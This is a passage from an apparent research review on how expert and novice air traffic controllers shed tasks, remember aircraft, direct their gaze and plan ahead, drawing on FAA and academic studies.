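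The remaining possibility is that experts shed work earlier. In the 125 percent example, a controller who drops a fifth of the work as soon as the overload begins never builds up a backlog. One who waits ten minutes is already two and a half minutes behind, and the same cut then holds the backlog at that level until the traffic eases or the controller drops something else. The two controllers may work at the same speed and have the same list of things to drop, but one recognizes the overload sooner.

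If experts shed tasks early, they should provide fewer optional services and postpone more requests than trainees as traffic builds, so they would score worse on a simple count of completed tasks. At the peak, however, they should have fewer separation problems. This advantage should largely disappear if the experimenter requires everyone to complete every task, whereas an advantage based on automatic routines should remain.

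Shedding tasks can also inconvenience pilots needlessly if the expected surge in traffic never comes. Controllers who stop monitoring to save time lose the activity most closely tied to fewer errors in the 1992 overload problem.

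## Memory tests: what controllers retain about their aircraft

A controller who sorts aircraft into those that matter and those that don't should remember more about the ones that matter. Researchers can check this with a memory test, which relies less on controllers' descriptions of their own work than interviews and replayed explanations do.

In a typical test, the researcher stops a simulation partway through, turns the controller away from the radar display and flight strips, and asks them to mark where each aircraft was on a map of the sector. The researcher then shows the true positions and call signs and asks for flight data, such as each aircraft's altitude and speed. Psychologists often use such tests to measure situation awareness, on the theory that people best recall what they have attended to and thought about. The scoring usually treats all aircraft alike, including those the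 controller has sensibly ignored.

A low score does not necessarily mean the controller was doing the job badly. The radar display shows each aircraft's call sign, altitude and ground speed in a small block of text beside its symbol, and the flight strip holds most of the other details. A controller who forgets a speed can find it again at a glance, provided they know where to look.

### Positions and details

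In 1988 Means and colleagues gave a test of this kind to three expert controllers. *The Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control* (Gronlund, Dougherty and colleagues, 1997) reports that the experts recalled more than 90 percent of their aircraft and placed about 95 percent within 10 nautical miles of their true positions. But when given an aircraft's call sign, they recalled its type 28 percent of the time and its ground speed only 6 percent of the time.

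The experts remembered twice as much flight data about "hot" aircraft, the ones they had controlled a great deal, as about "cold" ones. They may have remembered the hot aircraft better because they dealt with them more often. But aircraft that might conflict also need more instructions, so the experts may have remembered them because of the possible conflict. The 1988 test could not separate these explanations because the controllers chose which aircraft to handle. The difference in memory would be evidence that experts sort aircraft by importance only if it came from the possible conflicts, rather than being a by-product of repeated handling.

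In their first experiment, Gronlund and colleagues controlled the amount of contact by scripting the pilots' calls. The participants were 18 certified en route controllers who had become instructors at the FAA's academy. They worked 30-minute scenarios in a fictional sector they knew from teaching, with about 13 aircraft on the screen at a time. Some pilots requested either one or three altitude changes. Others called once or three times without needing a change, for instance to report turbulence and later smooth air.

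The controllers recalled 90 percent of the aircraft. They gave the correct altitude 71 percent of the time, but other flight data only 42 percent. The amount of contact made no significant difference. They recalled the altitude of 72 percent of aircraft that had changed altitude once and 66 percent of those that had changed three times. For aircraft that had only called in, they recalled 83 percent after either one call or three. An experiment with 18 people could miss a small benefit of repetition, but it should have detected anything close to the doubling in the 1988 test.

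Controllers seem to learn positions almost immediately. In one scenario, they took a surprise map test 30 seconds after taking over the sector and recalled 95 percent of the aircraft, of which there were about five. More than 60 percent of the aircraft controllers recalled on the maps belonged to no group they could name, which gives little support to the idea that they store traffic as groups or events.

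### Does importance improve memory?

The second experiment tested importance directly. Fourteen instructors, six of whom had taken part in the first experiment, each worked ten short scenarios in which they had to line up aircraft bound for the same airport. The researchers asked about pairs of aircraft in an active conflict, pairs whose routes would soon cross, and pairs that were close together but not in conflict.

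| Percent correct | Active conflict | Crossing soon | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 69 | 67 | 66 |
| Ground speed | 29 | 25 | 19 |
| Climbing, level or descending | 82 | 94 | 89 |
| Arrival, departure or overflight | 97 | 96 | 83 |
| Direction of flight | 75 | 82 | 82 |
| Destination | 93 | 47 | 51 |

An aircraft's importance had no consistent effect on how well controllers remembered facts about it. It made no difference to their recall of altitude, which controllers in the first experiment had rated among the most important facts to remember. They recalled destination much better for important aircraft, but this result is misleading. The aircraft in an active conflict were always going to the same airport, as were several others in the scenario, so a controller who remembered the conflict knew the destination of all of them.

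The comparison also had a flaw. Some aircraft in the "no conflict" pairs had been in conflict with others earlier in the scenario, so controllers may still have treated them as important. *Aircraft Importance and Its Relevance to Situation Awareness* (Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues, 1998) corrected this by using aircraft that were never in conflict.

Eleven certified controllers took part, again instructors at the academy. They had been certified for 14 years on average, but had last worked live traffic about four years earlier. This time they worked alone and marked their own strips. In one 30-minute scenario most aircraft followed standard routes, and in the other, also 30 minutes, most flew straight to their destinations. About 15 aircraft were on the screen when the researchers stopped the traffic.

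The researchers asked about four kinds of pairs. In a level conflict, two aircraft were converging at the same altitude and would lose separation in about two minutes. In a climbing conflict, also about two minutes away, one aircraft was climbing through the other's altitude. A future conflict was about ten minutes away. The aircraft in a harmless pair would never conflict with each other or with anything else in the scenario.

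Controllers recalled the positions of 79.6 percent of the aircraft, with an average error of 9.6 nautical miles. They remembered the positions of harmless aircraft about as well as those of the others, but they recalled altitude significantly better for aircraft in level and future conflicts than for harmless ones. They recalled the exact ground speed only 20.6 percent of the time, and the aircraft's importance made no difference.

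### Sorting by position

Gronlund and colleagues suggest that controllers first learn where every aircraft is and use the positions to sort them into important and unimportant aircraft. They then concentrate on remembering the altitudes of the important ones. This would explain why controllers remembered the positions of harmless aircraft but often forgot their altitudes.

Suppose a controller has fifteen aircraft and can see from the map that nine of them will not come near any other in the next ten minutes. The remaining six form three pairs whose routes cross. The controller can separate the traffic by remembering the positions of all fifteen aircraft but the altitudes of only those six, which is 21 facts instead of 30. Knowing the positions also makes it quick to look up anything else.

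Controllers can't sort aircraft by position alone, however. Two aircraft on crossing routes are safe if one is 4,000 feet above the other, so the controller has to read the altitudes of those six at least once. Position is mainly useful for ruling out aircraft whose altitudes the controller doesn't need to compare.

Gronlund and colleagues also argue that controllers use just two categories and don't rank aircraft by urgency, because controllers remembered altitudes about equally well for conflicts two minutes and ten minutes away. But the researchers always asked about the future conflicts first and the level conflicts last. Memory for the most urgent aircraft may have started out better and faded while the controllers answered the other questions. The order can't explain why controllers remembered harmless aircraft less well than level conflicts, since the questions about harmless aircraft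 came earlier. The experiment is therefore better evidence that importance affects memory than that controllers use only two categories.

Controllers remembered exact altitudes better than approximate ones, although the researchers had expected them to save effort by remembering altitudes loosely, for example that one aircraft was higher than another. With the score expected from guessing subtracted, controllers scored 46.5 points on exact altitudes, 24.9 on which aircraft was higher and 19.2 on giving a range that contained the altitude. This subtraction favors exact answers, because guesses are least likely to be right there and so less is subtracted. But the score for exact altitudes was still highest as a share of the maximum possible after subtraction, at about 52 percent, compared with 37 and 38 percent for the other two. These controllers seem to have saved effort by leaving out some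 altitudes rather than remembering all of them roughly.

Memory for speed followed a different pattern. In the 1997 scenarios, where controllers used speed to line up arrivals, they seldom knew exact speeds but often knew which of two aircraft was faster. In the 1998 scenarios, which did not involve lining up arrivals, they did no better than chance at recalling which was faster. Gronlund, Ohrt and colleagues (1998) conclude in *Role of Memory in Air Traffic Control* that controllers filter information by task as well as by aircraft, and take in speed when they need it. A memory test that asks for exact speeds can therefore miss the relative speeds that controllers use.

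### The climbing aircraft

One result does not fit the theory that controllers remember what matters. In the climbing conflicts, controllers recalled the level aircraft's altitude 72.2 percent of the time but the climbing aircraft's only 18.3 percent, even though the climbing aircraft was causing the conflict and the two were about two minutes from a loss of separation. An experienced controller who advised the researchers estimated that any aircraft had about ten plausible altitudes, so guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

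The wording of the question may partly explain the low score for climbing aircraft. It asked for the altitude to which the controller had cleared the aircraft to climb, and some participants may have tried to estimate its altitude at that moment instead. But also accepting any answer within 2,000 feet of the current altitude raised the score only to 30.3 percent. The climbing aircraft's recent entry into the sector, which left less time to learn about them, is unlikely to explain the score. The aircraft in future conflicts had also just arrived, and controllers remembered their altitudes well.

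The second experiment of 1997 may show the same problem. For pairs that would soon cross, controllers were right 94 percent of the time about whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending, and all of those aircraft were level. For aircraft in active conflicts, 56 percent of which were level, they were right 82 percent of the time. If they recognized level aircraft equally well in both cases, they were right about only two-thirds of the climbing and descending aircraft in the active conflicts.

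The controllers in the 1998 experiment did not seem to know that their memory for climbing aircraft was poor. The researchers asked them for a range that they were 95 percent certain contained the altitude. People who judge their own memory well give wide ranges when they are unsure.

| Aircraft in a climbing conflict | Exact altitude correct | Average width of range | Range contained the altitude |
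|---|---|---|---|
| Level aircraft | 72.2% | 3,280 feet | 80.4% |
| Climbing aircraft | 18.3% | 1,303 feet | 45.4% |

The altitude ranges for climbing aircraft should have contained the actual altitude 95% of the time, but did so less than half the time. They were also narrower than the ranges for level aircraft, although the controllers knew far less about the climbing ones.

Overconfidence is more dangerous than knowingly forgetting, because a controller who is sure of the wrong altitude has no reason to check the display. The controllers in both 1997 experiments were also overconfident. Gronlund and colleagues point out that controllers don't get prompt or clear feedback, which makes it hard for them to learn how far to trust their memory.

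The researchers did not generalize from the result for climbing aircraft, because their scenarios or method may have produced it. They still thought it worth following up, partly because altitude changes play a large part in real errors. They suggested a display that colors climbing aircraft by their height relative to other traffic.

### Comparisons with less experienced controllers

All these experiments tested only experienced controllers. *A Naturalistic Study of Long-term Working Memory Capacity* (Jaworski, 2013) also tested only experienced controllers, three retirees with 23 to 34 years of experience. They tended to recall an aircraft's position first, which then seemed to bring its other details to mind. Jaworski planned to repeat the study with novices. Without such a comparison, we cannot treat better memory for important aircraft as a sign of expertise, because trainees may also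 remember the aircraft they are worried about.

In 1971, the French psychologist André Bisseret compared what people at three levels of qualification, from trainees to senior controllers, remembered about their aircraft. *Air Traffic Controller Memory Enhancement* (Vingelis, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1990) describes how he gave them flight strips for 5, 8 or 11 aircraft and told them he was studying how long they took to solve the traffic problem. Then, without warning, he took the strips away and asked for everything they could remember. The surprise is a strength of the experiment. Gronlund's participants knew that questions were coming, and three of those in the second experiment said they had sometimes tried to memorize more than usual.

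More experienced controllers recalled more aircraft, and everyone recalled fewer as traffic increased. Vingelis and colleagues report these effects separately, so it is unclear whether heavy traffic reduced recall more for trainees. People recalled about three facts per aircraft, regardless of experience or traffic. They remembered altitude and relative position best. Most of their mistakes placed aircraft ahead of their true positions, which Bisseret took as a sign that controllers remember traffic in terms of where it is going.

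Experts recalled more aircraft than trainees and the same number of facts about each, so they recalled more facts overall. This is evidence against the idea that experts save effort by storing less, because they should then have recalled fewer facts. Vingelis and colleagues think that experts combine information into larger units. A simpler possibility is that experts read strips faster and had studied more aircraft by the time Bisseret took the strips away. They would then have recalled more aircraft even if their memory was no better. The count of aircraft also doesn't show whether the additional ones that experts recalled were important.

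Other research supports this. In *Air Traffic Controller Working Memory*, Stein and Garland (1993) reviewed several studies, including one by Bisseret (1970). They conclude that skilled controllers use their mental picture of the traffic as a kind of second display, which helps them remember aircraft, and that this picture improves with expertise.

Experts also seem to take in positions faster. In *Expert-novice differences in visual information processing in air traffic control* (2010), certified and trainee controllers looked at a radar picture for five seconds, then drew what they had seen on a blank map. The experts reproduced larger groups of aircraft, covered a wider area and were more accurate. If controllers sort their traffic by position, a trainee who takes longer to learn the positions will start sorting later. The test was too short to show what either group would have remembered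 after working the traffic.

The five-second method comes from research on chess. Jaworski recounts a 1973 experiment by Chase and Simon in which expert players reproduced positions from real games almost perfectly after a brief look, but did no better than beginners when the pieces stood in impossible positions. Their advantage came from recognizing familiar patterns. Jaworski also describes a 2004 study by Sohn and Doane in which expert pilots had no better general memory than novices but remembered meaningful cockpit displays better. Expert controllers probably benefit from knowledge in the same way, so their memory should suffer when traffic leaves its usual routes. The 1998 experiment gives some support for this. Controllers recalled 63 percent of exact altitudes in the scenario with standard routes but only 50 percent in the one with direct routes, although the scenarios may have differed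 in other ways.

Expert controllers remember where nearly all their aircraft are, including the harmless ones, and they recall more aircraft than less experienced controllers do. The claim that experts remember only what is relevant is therefore too strong. They are selective about altitude, but nobody has shown that they are more selective than trainees or better at choosing which altitudes to remember.

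Giving the 1998 test to trainees as well as certified controllers would help settle this. If experts simply remember more, they should outperform trainees by similar amounts on important and harmless aircraft. If they are better at sorting important aircraft from harmless ones, the difference in recall between the two types should be larger for experts. The researchers would also have to ask participants which aircraft they had considered important, because a trainee who concentrated on the wrong aircraft would otherwise seem to have no system.

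Trainees might even remember harmless aircraft better than experienced controllers do. Gronlund and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment in which novice programmers sometimes remembered irrelevant details better than experts did. Bisseret found that trainees did not recall more aircraft in total than experienced controllers, but they could still have recalled more of the harmless ones.

### The case for forgetting

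The psychologist V. David Hopkin argued in 1980 that forgetting may be as vital a skill for controllers as remembering. An aircraft's altitude can change several times as it crosses a sector, and a controller who still remembers the earlier altitudes might confuse one of them with the current one. Stein and Garland also cite Hopkin's later argument that a controller working on one problem is better off not recalling problems too different to help.

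The first 1997 experiment gives limited evidence on whether controllers confuse an aircraft's old altitudes with its current one. Only one of the wrong altitudes they gave matched an earlier altitude of the same aircraft. Either they were good at discarding old altitudes, as Hopkin would hope, or old altitudes seldom cause confusion. In laboratory studies, people told to forget some material had more attention left for other tasks. But Stein and Garland caution that these were college students forgetting meaningless items, which may have little to do with discarding the details of a real flight.

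Gronlund and colleagues say they cannot tell whether remembering less about harmless aircraft is the best strategy, because existing performance measures covered too long a period to connect a memory lapse with what the controller did next. They also do not know why controllers remembered anything about the altitudes of harmless aircraft. Controllers may have done so without effort, but if it took effort, better training or displays might help them direct that effort to the aircraft that matter.

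The experiment also favored selective memory, because the harmless aircraft stayed harmless until the end of the scenario and forgetting them had no consequences. In a real sector, an aircraft that the controller has set aside can start to matter again. A fair test would include such changes and measure how long controllers take to notice them and look up what they have forgotten.

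## Eye tracking: where experts and novices look

Memory tests take place after the traffic has stopped, so they give only indirect evidence of how controllers divided their attention. Eye tracking is more direct because a camera follows controllers' eyes as they work, and software works out where on the display they are looking. Researchers can then compare what experts and trainees look at, for how long and in what order.

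### What eye movements measure

The eyes move in jumps, called saccades, separated by pauses, called fixations. Fixations typically last about 180 to 300 milliseconds, according to Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*. People take in visual detail during fixations and almost none during saccades. A scan path is the sequence of fixations and saccades, so it records the order in which a person looked at things. Time to first fixation is the delay between a picture appearing and the eyes first landing on a particular area, such as an aircraft. A short delay suggests that the person knew where to look, or that the area stood out.

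People do not always attend to what they are looking at, so the strong eye-mind hypothesis can be wrong. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging Objects* (Eisma, Looijestijn and de Winter, 2020) describes this hypothesis as the idea that people are thinking about whatever their eyes are fixed on. *Air traffic control visual scanning* (Stein, 1992) reports that controllers who have made an error often say they did not see information that was right in front of them. Some of them may have looked straight at it while thinking about something else. People can also notice things without looking directly at them. *Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) cites research in which chess grandmasters located the pieces giving check without moving their eyes.

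Controllers can notice an aircraft without looking directly at it, which is a particular problem when using eye tracking to compare experts with novices. In *Expert-novice differences in visual information processing in air traffic control*, experts redrew a wider area of the radar picture than trainees did. They may also see more around the point they are looking at, in which case eye tracking would make them seem to ignore more than they do.

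### Learning what to ignore

The information-reduction hypothesis holds that practice teaches people what to ignore. Haider and Frensch (1999), in *Eye movement during skill acquisition*, tested it by asking people to check whether strings such as "E [4] J K L" followed the alphabet. The number shows how many letters are missing, so this string is correct because four letters come between E and J. If mistakes occur only around the number, people don't need to read K and L. Eye movements in the second experiment suggested that people stopped looking at the redundant letters, rather than reading them and then disregarding them.

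That difference matters to a busy controller, because reading an aircraft's altitude takes a glance even if the controller then dismisses the aircraft. But unlike the redundant letters in a string, an aircraft that is harmless now may not stay harmless, so controllers can't permanently learn which aircraft to skip. The hypothesis applies more easily to types of information, such as ground speed, which controllers in the memory tests seldom remembered.

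Gegenfurtner and colleagues combined the results of 65 publications on experts in sports, medicine, transportation and other fields. They expressed each difference between experts and novices as a correlation, where 0 means no difference and a negative number means experts scored lower.

| Experts compared with novices | Correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on relevant areas | +.53 | 185 |
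| Fixations on redundant areas | −.31 | 65 |
| Length of each fixation on redundant areas | −.43 | 147 |
| All fixations | −.04 | 949 |

The results fit the hypothesis. Experts made about as many fixations as novices but directed more of them to relevant areas. The figure for fixations on redundant areas is the least certain because it comes from only three datasets. Gegenfurtner and colleagues warn that these figures show the size of the differences, not that expertise caused them.

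### Ordering arrivals on a still picture

Van Meeuwen, Jarodzka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 31 people at three levels of expertise in the Netherlands (*Identification of effective visual problem solving strategies in a complex visual domain*, 2014). Their 2011 paper, *Expertise development for a visual task*, describes the groups as 10 fully licensed controllers, 9 trainees in the final phase of on-the-job training and 12 trainees in the initial phase. The participants looked at nine still radar pictures (three easy, three of medium difficulty and three difficult) and named the best order of arrival for all the aircraft shown.

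Experts and intermediates found better solutions than novices. Experts were also faster than the other two groups and reported less mental effort. Jarodzka, Holmqvist and Gruber (2017), in *Eye tracking in Educational Science*, give these averages:

| Measure | Experts | Intermediates | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the solution | 4.63 | 4.30 | 3.82 |
| Similarity of solutions | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
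| Time to first fixation on aircraft | 41.59 | 54.60 | 65.06 |
| Time to first fixation on destination | 38.38 | 36.62 | 25.37 |

Jarodzka and colleagues report the times in seconds, which is hard to believe. Stein notes that people commonly make three to five fixations per second. At that rate, an expert would have made at least 120 fixations on a radar picture before looking at an aircraft. The unit may be wrong, or the figures may be totals for several pictures. The comparisons between groups don't depend on the unit, as long as it is the same for everyone. Experts took 36 percent less time than novices to reach the aircraft, and novices took 34 percent less time than experts to reach the destination.

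Van Meeuwen and colleagues interpret the novices' focus on the destination as means-end analysis, or working backward from the goal. In *Visual Problem Solving and Selfregulation in Training Air Traffic Control* (van Meeuwen, 2013), the experts seem to work forward from the information in front of them instead. A simpler explanation is that the novices had to search for the destination, while the experts already knew where it was. But a brief search would not fully explain why the novices also spent more time looking at it.

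Intermediates looked at the content of the pictures more than experts did and moved their eyes between areas more often, yet their solutions were not clearly worse. They seem to have learned what matters but still checked more of it than an expert needs to. Van Meeuwen therefore suggests that training for intermediates should show the minimum information needed for a safe decision. The experts reached similar solutions with less looking and less effort. This is close to what saving effort means, although the participants were not handling heavy traffic.

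The researchers also tested everyone's spatial ability, such as imagining how an object would look when rotated, to check whether natural ability explained some of the experts' advantage. They found no difference between the groups, so spatial ability is an unlikely explanation, although with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The similarity figures describe the solutions people chose, not their scan paths. They are also less informative than they seem, because if a picture has one best order of arrival, people who come close to it will necessarily give similar answers. Similar answers don't require similar eye movements, and experts in other fields may vary more than novices in how they look. When Jarodzka and other colleagues tracked people identifying how reef fish swim, the experts' scan paths were slightly less alike than the novices' (67 percent similarity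 versus 72 percent).

The task is the largest limitation for the claim about selective attention, because participants had to put every aircraft in order and could not dismiss any as "not a factor". The experiment can show that experts choose better among types of information, such as aircraft and destinations, but not that they choose better among aircraft. An earlier poster by van Meeuwen, Jarodzka and colleagues, with 21 participants, comes closer to showing this, as it reports that experts and intermediates identified conflicts that novices did not notice.

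It is also hard to decide which looks count as relevant. Experts often looked at the background between aircraft, and Jarodzka and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts were treating several aircraft as one group. Strong chess players similarly look between the pieces. The background holds no flight data, so a researcher who counted only aircraft as relevant would conclude that these looks were wasted.

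### Looking for conflicts

Experiments on conflict detection show that looking between aircraft does not require expertise. Eisma and colleagues describe one by Hunter and Parush in which university students watching two converging aircraft looked between them more than toward the point where the aircraft would meet. Hunter and Parush used only one traffic situation and a fairly inaccurate eye tracker, but their result makes looking between aircraft a doubtful sign of expert grouping.

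Eisma and colleagues showed 35 students and recent graduates 36 videos, each 20 seconds long, of two dots moving toward each other. Participants held down a key whenever they thought the dots would collide. When the paths met at 30 degrees, people followed the dots smoothly with their eyes. At 100 and especially 150 degrees, their eyes jumped more often and they glanced toward the possible collision point. The arrangement of the traffic alone can therefore change how people look at it. Researchers comparing experts and novices have to show both groups the same traffic, or they may mistake such changes for differences in skill.

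These participants had no training in air traffic control, so they are a poor substitute for trainees, who have learned the rules and the display. The screen also showed only two dots, so participants had nothing to ignore.

Eisma and colleagues describe a more relevant experiment by Pompanon and Raufaste, who tracked the eyes of 30 experienced controllers judging pairs of aircraft. Pompanon and Raufaste used the controllers' first glances and response times to propose that a controller first checks whether the two aircraft are converging, then compares their altitudes, and only then works out whether their paths will conflict. This order would save effort, because a pair that is moving apart needs no further checks. It also fits the memory tests, which suggested that controllers first sort traffic by position. But the experiment included no trainees, who may use the same order and take longer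 over each step.

### Moving traffic

A still picture doesn't change and has no radio calls, so ignoring part of it carries little risk. Jarodzka and colleagues describe a follow-up with 12 people of varying expertise in a realistic airport simulation that included talking to co-workers. In the first analyses, novices looked mainly at their own area of responsibility. More experienced people looked outside it more often, including at the places where flights started and landed.

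This is very different from the result with still pictures, where novices concentrated on the destination more than experts did. Experts in the simulation looked farther afield, and Jarodzka and colleagues think this helped them plan. If so, expert attention is selective but not always narrower. A trainee who looks only at their own sector also ignores a great deal, and may miss information they need.

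Stein's 1992 experiment for the FAA also used moving traffic. Six certified controllers and four trainees from a busy approach control facility worked 30-minute simulations of their home airspace at two levels of workload. The certified controllers fixated more often and for less time than the trainees. Novices usually make more fixations than experts on still pictures, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that this difference disappears or slightly reverses with moving ones. Frequent, short fixations make sense when what a controller last saw of any aircraft's position may be out of date within seconds.

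Stein's eye tracker could not show which objects people were looking at, so the certified controllers may have been checking important aircraft more often or checking everything more often. Their faster scanning did not necessarily lead to better performance. Wearing the device may also have affected the groups differently. Certified controllers had fewer conflicts with neighboring sectors when they wore it, and trainees had more. With only ten people, this pattern could be due to chance, but it makes small differences in eye movements harder to trust.

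### Does selectivity grow with traffic?

When traffic doubles, controllers spend less time looking at each aircraft, even if they are no more selective than before. A controller who spends a full minute looking at aircraft, for example, has half as long for each one on average.

| Traffic (invented figures) | Seconds per relevant aircraft | Seconds per irrelevant aircraft | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
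| 10 aircraft | 8 | 4 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 aircraft, equally selective | 4 | 2 | 2 to 1 |
| 20 aircraft, more selective | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |

The controller spends less time on each irrelevant aircraft in both of the busier cases, so only the change in the ratio shows greater selectivity. If being more selective is a skill that comes with expertise, the ratio should rise more for experts than for trainees.

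None of the experiments described here shows this. Van Meeuwen and colleagues set out to test whether the difficulty of the pictures changed the differences between groups. Their 2011 poster reports separate effects of expertise and difficulty, but does not report that the gap between groups widened as the pictures became harder. Stein varied workload and experience together, but he did not know where people looked, so he could not calculate such a ratio.

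The most useful evidence on the effects of traffic comes from an FAA experiment that included no trainees. Willems, Allen and Stein (1999), in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Visual Scanning II*, gave 12 certified approach controllers either 6 or 12 aircraft every 15 minutes. Some scenarios also had irrelevant aircraft passing high overhead. In heavier traffic, controllers looked at the radar less often and at the keyboard more often, apparently because they had more flight data to enter. This left them less time for both relevant and irrelevant aircraft.

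The high aircraft made controllers feel busier in light traffic but had little effect on their ratings in heavy traffic. Controllers may have become better at ignoring these aircraft when busy, or a little extra work may have been harder to notice because their ratings were already higher. The ratings alone don't show which explanation is right.

Willems and colleagues also found that controllers settled into a more structured scanning pattern as each scenario developed, favoring the densest traffic. They kept to this pattern when other aircraft entered their controlled airspace unexpectedly, and noticed some of these intruders late or not at all. All 12 controllers were certified, so expertise did not prevent the problem, though trainees might have missed even more.

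*Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers* (2025) examined where controllers look as radar monitoring becomes more complex. A study could test both the benefit and the risk of selective attention by giving experts and trainees the same range of traffic, with a few unexpected intruders. If experts have learned which aircraft they can safely ignore, they should look less at harmless traffic as the load grows and still find the intruders at least as quickly as trainees do. If they found the intruders later than trainees, their apparent efficiency would come partly from no longer checking the quiet parts of the sector.

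## Interviews, surveys and experiments on planning ahead

To study planning, researchers mostly have to ask controllers about it or get them to plan out loud, because an eye tracker can record which aircraft a controller is looking at, but not whether the controller is thinking about where it is now or where it will be in ten minutes. The most detailed comparison of experts and novices has conflicting results on whether experts plan further ahead, as they are generally thought to.

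### The conflict in the FAA analysis

The FAA's 1992 cognitive task analysis calls long-term planning a mark of expertise. Yet when participants explained replays of their simulator problems, experts mentioned an average of 12.2 planning strategies, and less experienced participants mentioned 15.5. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .055), and the report's tests overstate the certainty of differences between groups.

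Experts mentioned 21 percent fewer planning strategies than novices did, but the gap for strategies of all kinds was slightly larger. Planning therefore made up at least as large a share of the experts' explanations as of the novices'. The count is poor evidence that experts planned less, and it doesn't suggest that they planned more.

The results for waiting fit the report's view of expertise better. The novice group chose to "wait and see" 13 times, while the intermediate and expert groups did so only twice each. If the difference is real, trainees stop relying on this strategy long before they become experts. But with groups this small, one or two hesitant novices could have produced most of the 13.

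Even experts gave up much of their long-term planning in the overload problem. Planning ahead may therefore be useful mainly before traffic peaks, because it leaves controllers less to do during the peak.

### What waiting can cost

Waiting can save effort, because many possible conflicts never develop. But the controller has to keep checking the aircraft, and may forget to. D'Arcy and Della Rocco (2001), in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning*, describe a near-collision in November 1975 that began with a decision to wait. A controller in Cleveland had cleared a DC-10 to climb through 35,000 feet, where an L-1011 was cruising in the opposite direction. The controller noticed the possible conflict but decided to watch it and step in if necessary.

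The controller then got busy with other tasks, and a colleague took over the position one minute before the aircraft met. The colleague needed 50 seconds to find the conflict and told the DC-10 to descend. Its captain had seen the other aircraft a second earlier and avoided it, but the maneuver injured 24 people. The plan to keep watching failed because it depended on one person's memory.

Waiting can also make a problem take more effort to solve. Suppose three arriving aircraft are flying toward a merging point in a line, ten miles apart. A fourth is approaching from another direction and will reach the point at the same time as the first. All four are flying at 420 knots, or seven miles a minute, and must be ten miles apart after they merge.

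If the controller acts when the fourth aircraft and the leader of the line are each 150 miles from the merging point, telling the fourth aircraft to fly 30 knots faster is enough. It will reach the point in 20 minutes, with the leader ten miles behind it. This takes one instruction, or two if the aircraft later has to return to its normal speed.

Five minutes before the merge, the fourth aircraft would have to fly at almost 590 knots to get ten miles ahead, which is too fast for an airliner in still air. The controller could fit it in behind the leader, but then it and the last two aircraft in the line would each have to drop back ten miles. Turning all three off their routes and back would take six instructions. Sending the fourth aircraft to the end of the line would take only two but delay it by more than four minutes.

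The early solution depends on a good forecast. If an unexpected headwind slows the fourth aircraft by 30 knots, the ten-mile gap disappears and the controller has to solve the problem again. Planning further ahead is therefore not always better, and a skilled controller may deliberately postpone some decisions.

### Why experts might mention fewer plans

Experts might have mentioned fewer plans because each of their plans covered more. According to D'Arcy and Della Rocco's summary of the FAA analysis, experienced controllers' strategies included more aircraft and more control actions. For example, arranging six arrivals in one sequence is a single plan, but a controller who handles each neighboring pair separately may describe five. D'Arcy and Della Rocco also cite research by Brehmer in which experienced people managing complex systems made fewer decisions, collected more information before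 each one and checked the result before making another.

Experts may also leave familiar plans unspoken. The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts and concluded that they usually recognize a type of situation and think of the normal response without comparing alternatives. Controllers who do this may not think they have made a plan worth mentioning.

The unfamiliar sector could also have reduced the experts' planning. In their own sector, experts know where and when traffic usually builds up, and can prepare for aircraft that have not yet appeared on the radar.

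These explanations may all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions. Researchers could pause the traffic and ask experts and novices what they intend to do with each aircraft over the next 15 minutes. If experts make larger plans, they should still describe only a few, but each plan should cover more aircraft and need fewer changes once the traffic restarts. If experts had left plans unspoken, they should describe many more when asked directly. To test the effect of the unfamiliar sector, researchers would need to have the same people work both their home sector and an invented one. If unfamiliarity held the experts back, their planning should improve more at home than the novices' does.

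### What controllers say about their own planning

D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed 100 controllers from six FAA regions, 68 of them from en route centers and the rest from towers and approach control facilities. Each interview lasted about 45 minutes and had 26 open-ended questions. The controllers had 4.5 to 36 years of experience, averaging 17.6, so the survey has no real novices and compares experienced controllers with more experienced ones.

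When asked how experience had changed their work, 23 controllers mentioned better planning and 10 said they acted earlier. Controllers also start planning before they take over a position. The 58 who gave a number had already decided on an average of 3.5 actions by then.

The researchers asked whether controllers had a backup plan, meaning an alternative they had thought out before giving the first instruction. Just knowing that something else could be done did not count. Of the 100 controllers, 65 said they always tried to have one, 5 said sometimes and 16 said never.

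| Answer | Controllers | Average experience |
|---|---|---|
| Always or sometimes prepares a backup plan | 70 | 18.4 years |
| Never prepares a backup plan | 16 | 14.8 years |
| Always acts at once if a conflict is uncertain | 34 | 19.4 years |
| Sometimes waits to see if a conflict develops | 62 | 16.7 years |
| Considers alternatives under high workload | 36 | 18.0 years |
| Uses the first satisfactory solution under high workload | 43 | 18.2 years |

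The differences in experience are statistically significant for backup plans (p = .02) and waiting (p = .007), but not for high workload (p = .55).

Experts may prepare more backup plans because they have seen plans fail, but use fewer because their first plans usually work. This could reconcile the result for backup plans with the FAA analysis, which found that experts had to use them less often. To check this, researchers would have to record how often controllers prepare backup plans as well as how often they need them.

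D'Arcy and Della Rocco suggest that experienced controllers may have learned the value of backup plans, or may find their first solution faster and have time left to prepare another. Experienced controllers may also just be less reluctant to admit that they prepare backup plans.

Age may also explain some of the additional backup plans. Experienced controllers tend to be older, and 45 participants said that age slows controllers down. Eleven said that older controllers compensate by relying more on planning. Some of the additional plans may therefore make up for slower reactions, and those would be weak evidence of how a trainee becomes an expert.

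Controllers' opinions about experience also varied with their own experience. The researchers asked whether novices or experienced controllers more often "bet on the come", or hope that aircraft will stay apart without making sure of it. Those who blamed novices averaged 20.1 years of experience, while those who blamed experienced controllers averaged 14.4. Controllers seem inclined to see this fault in the other group, so we should be cautious about experienced controllers' favorable accounts of their own habits.

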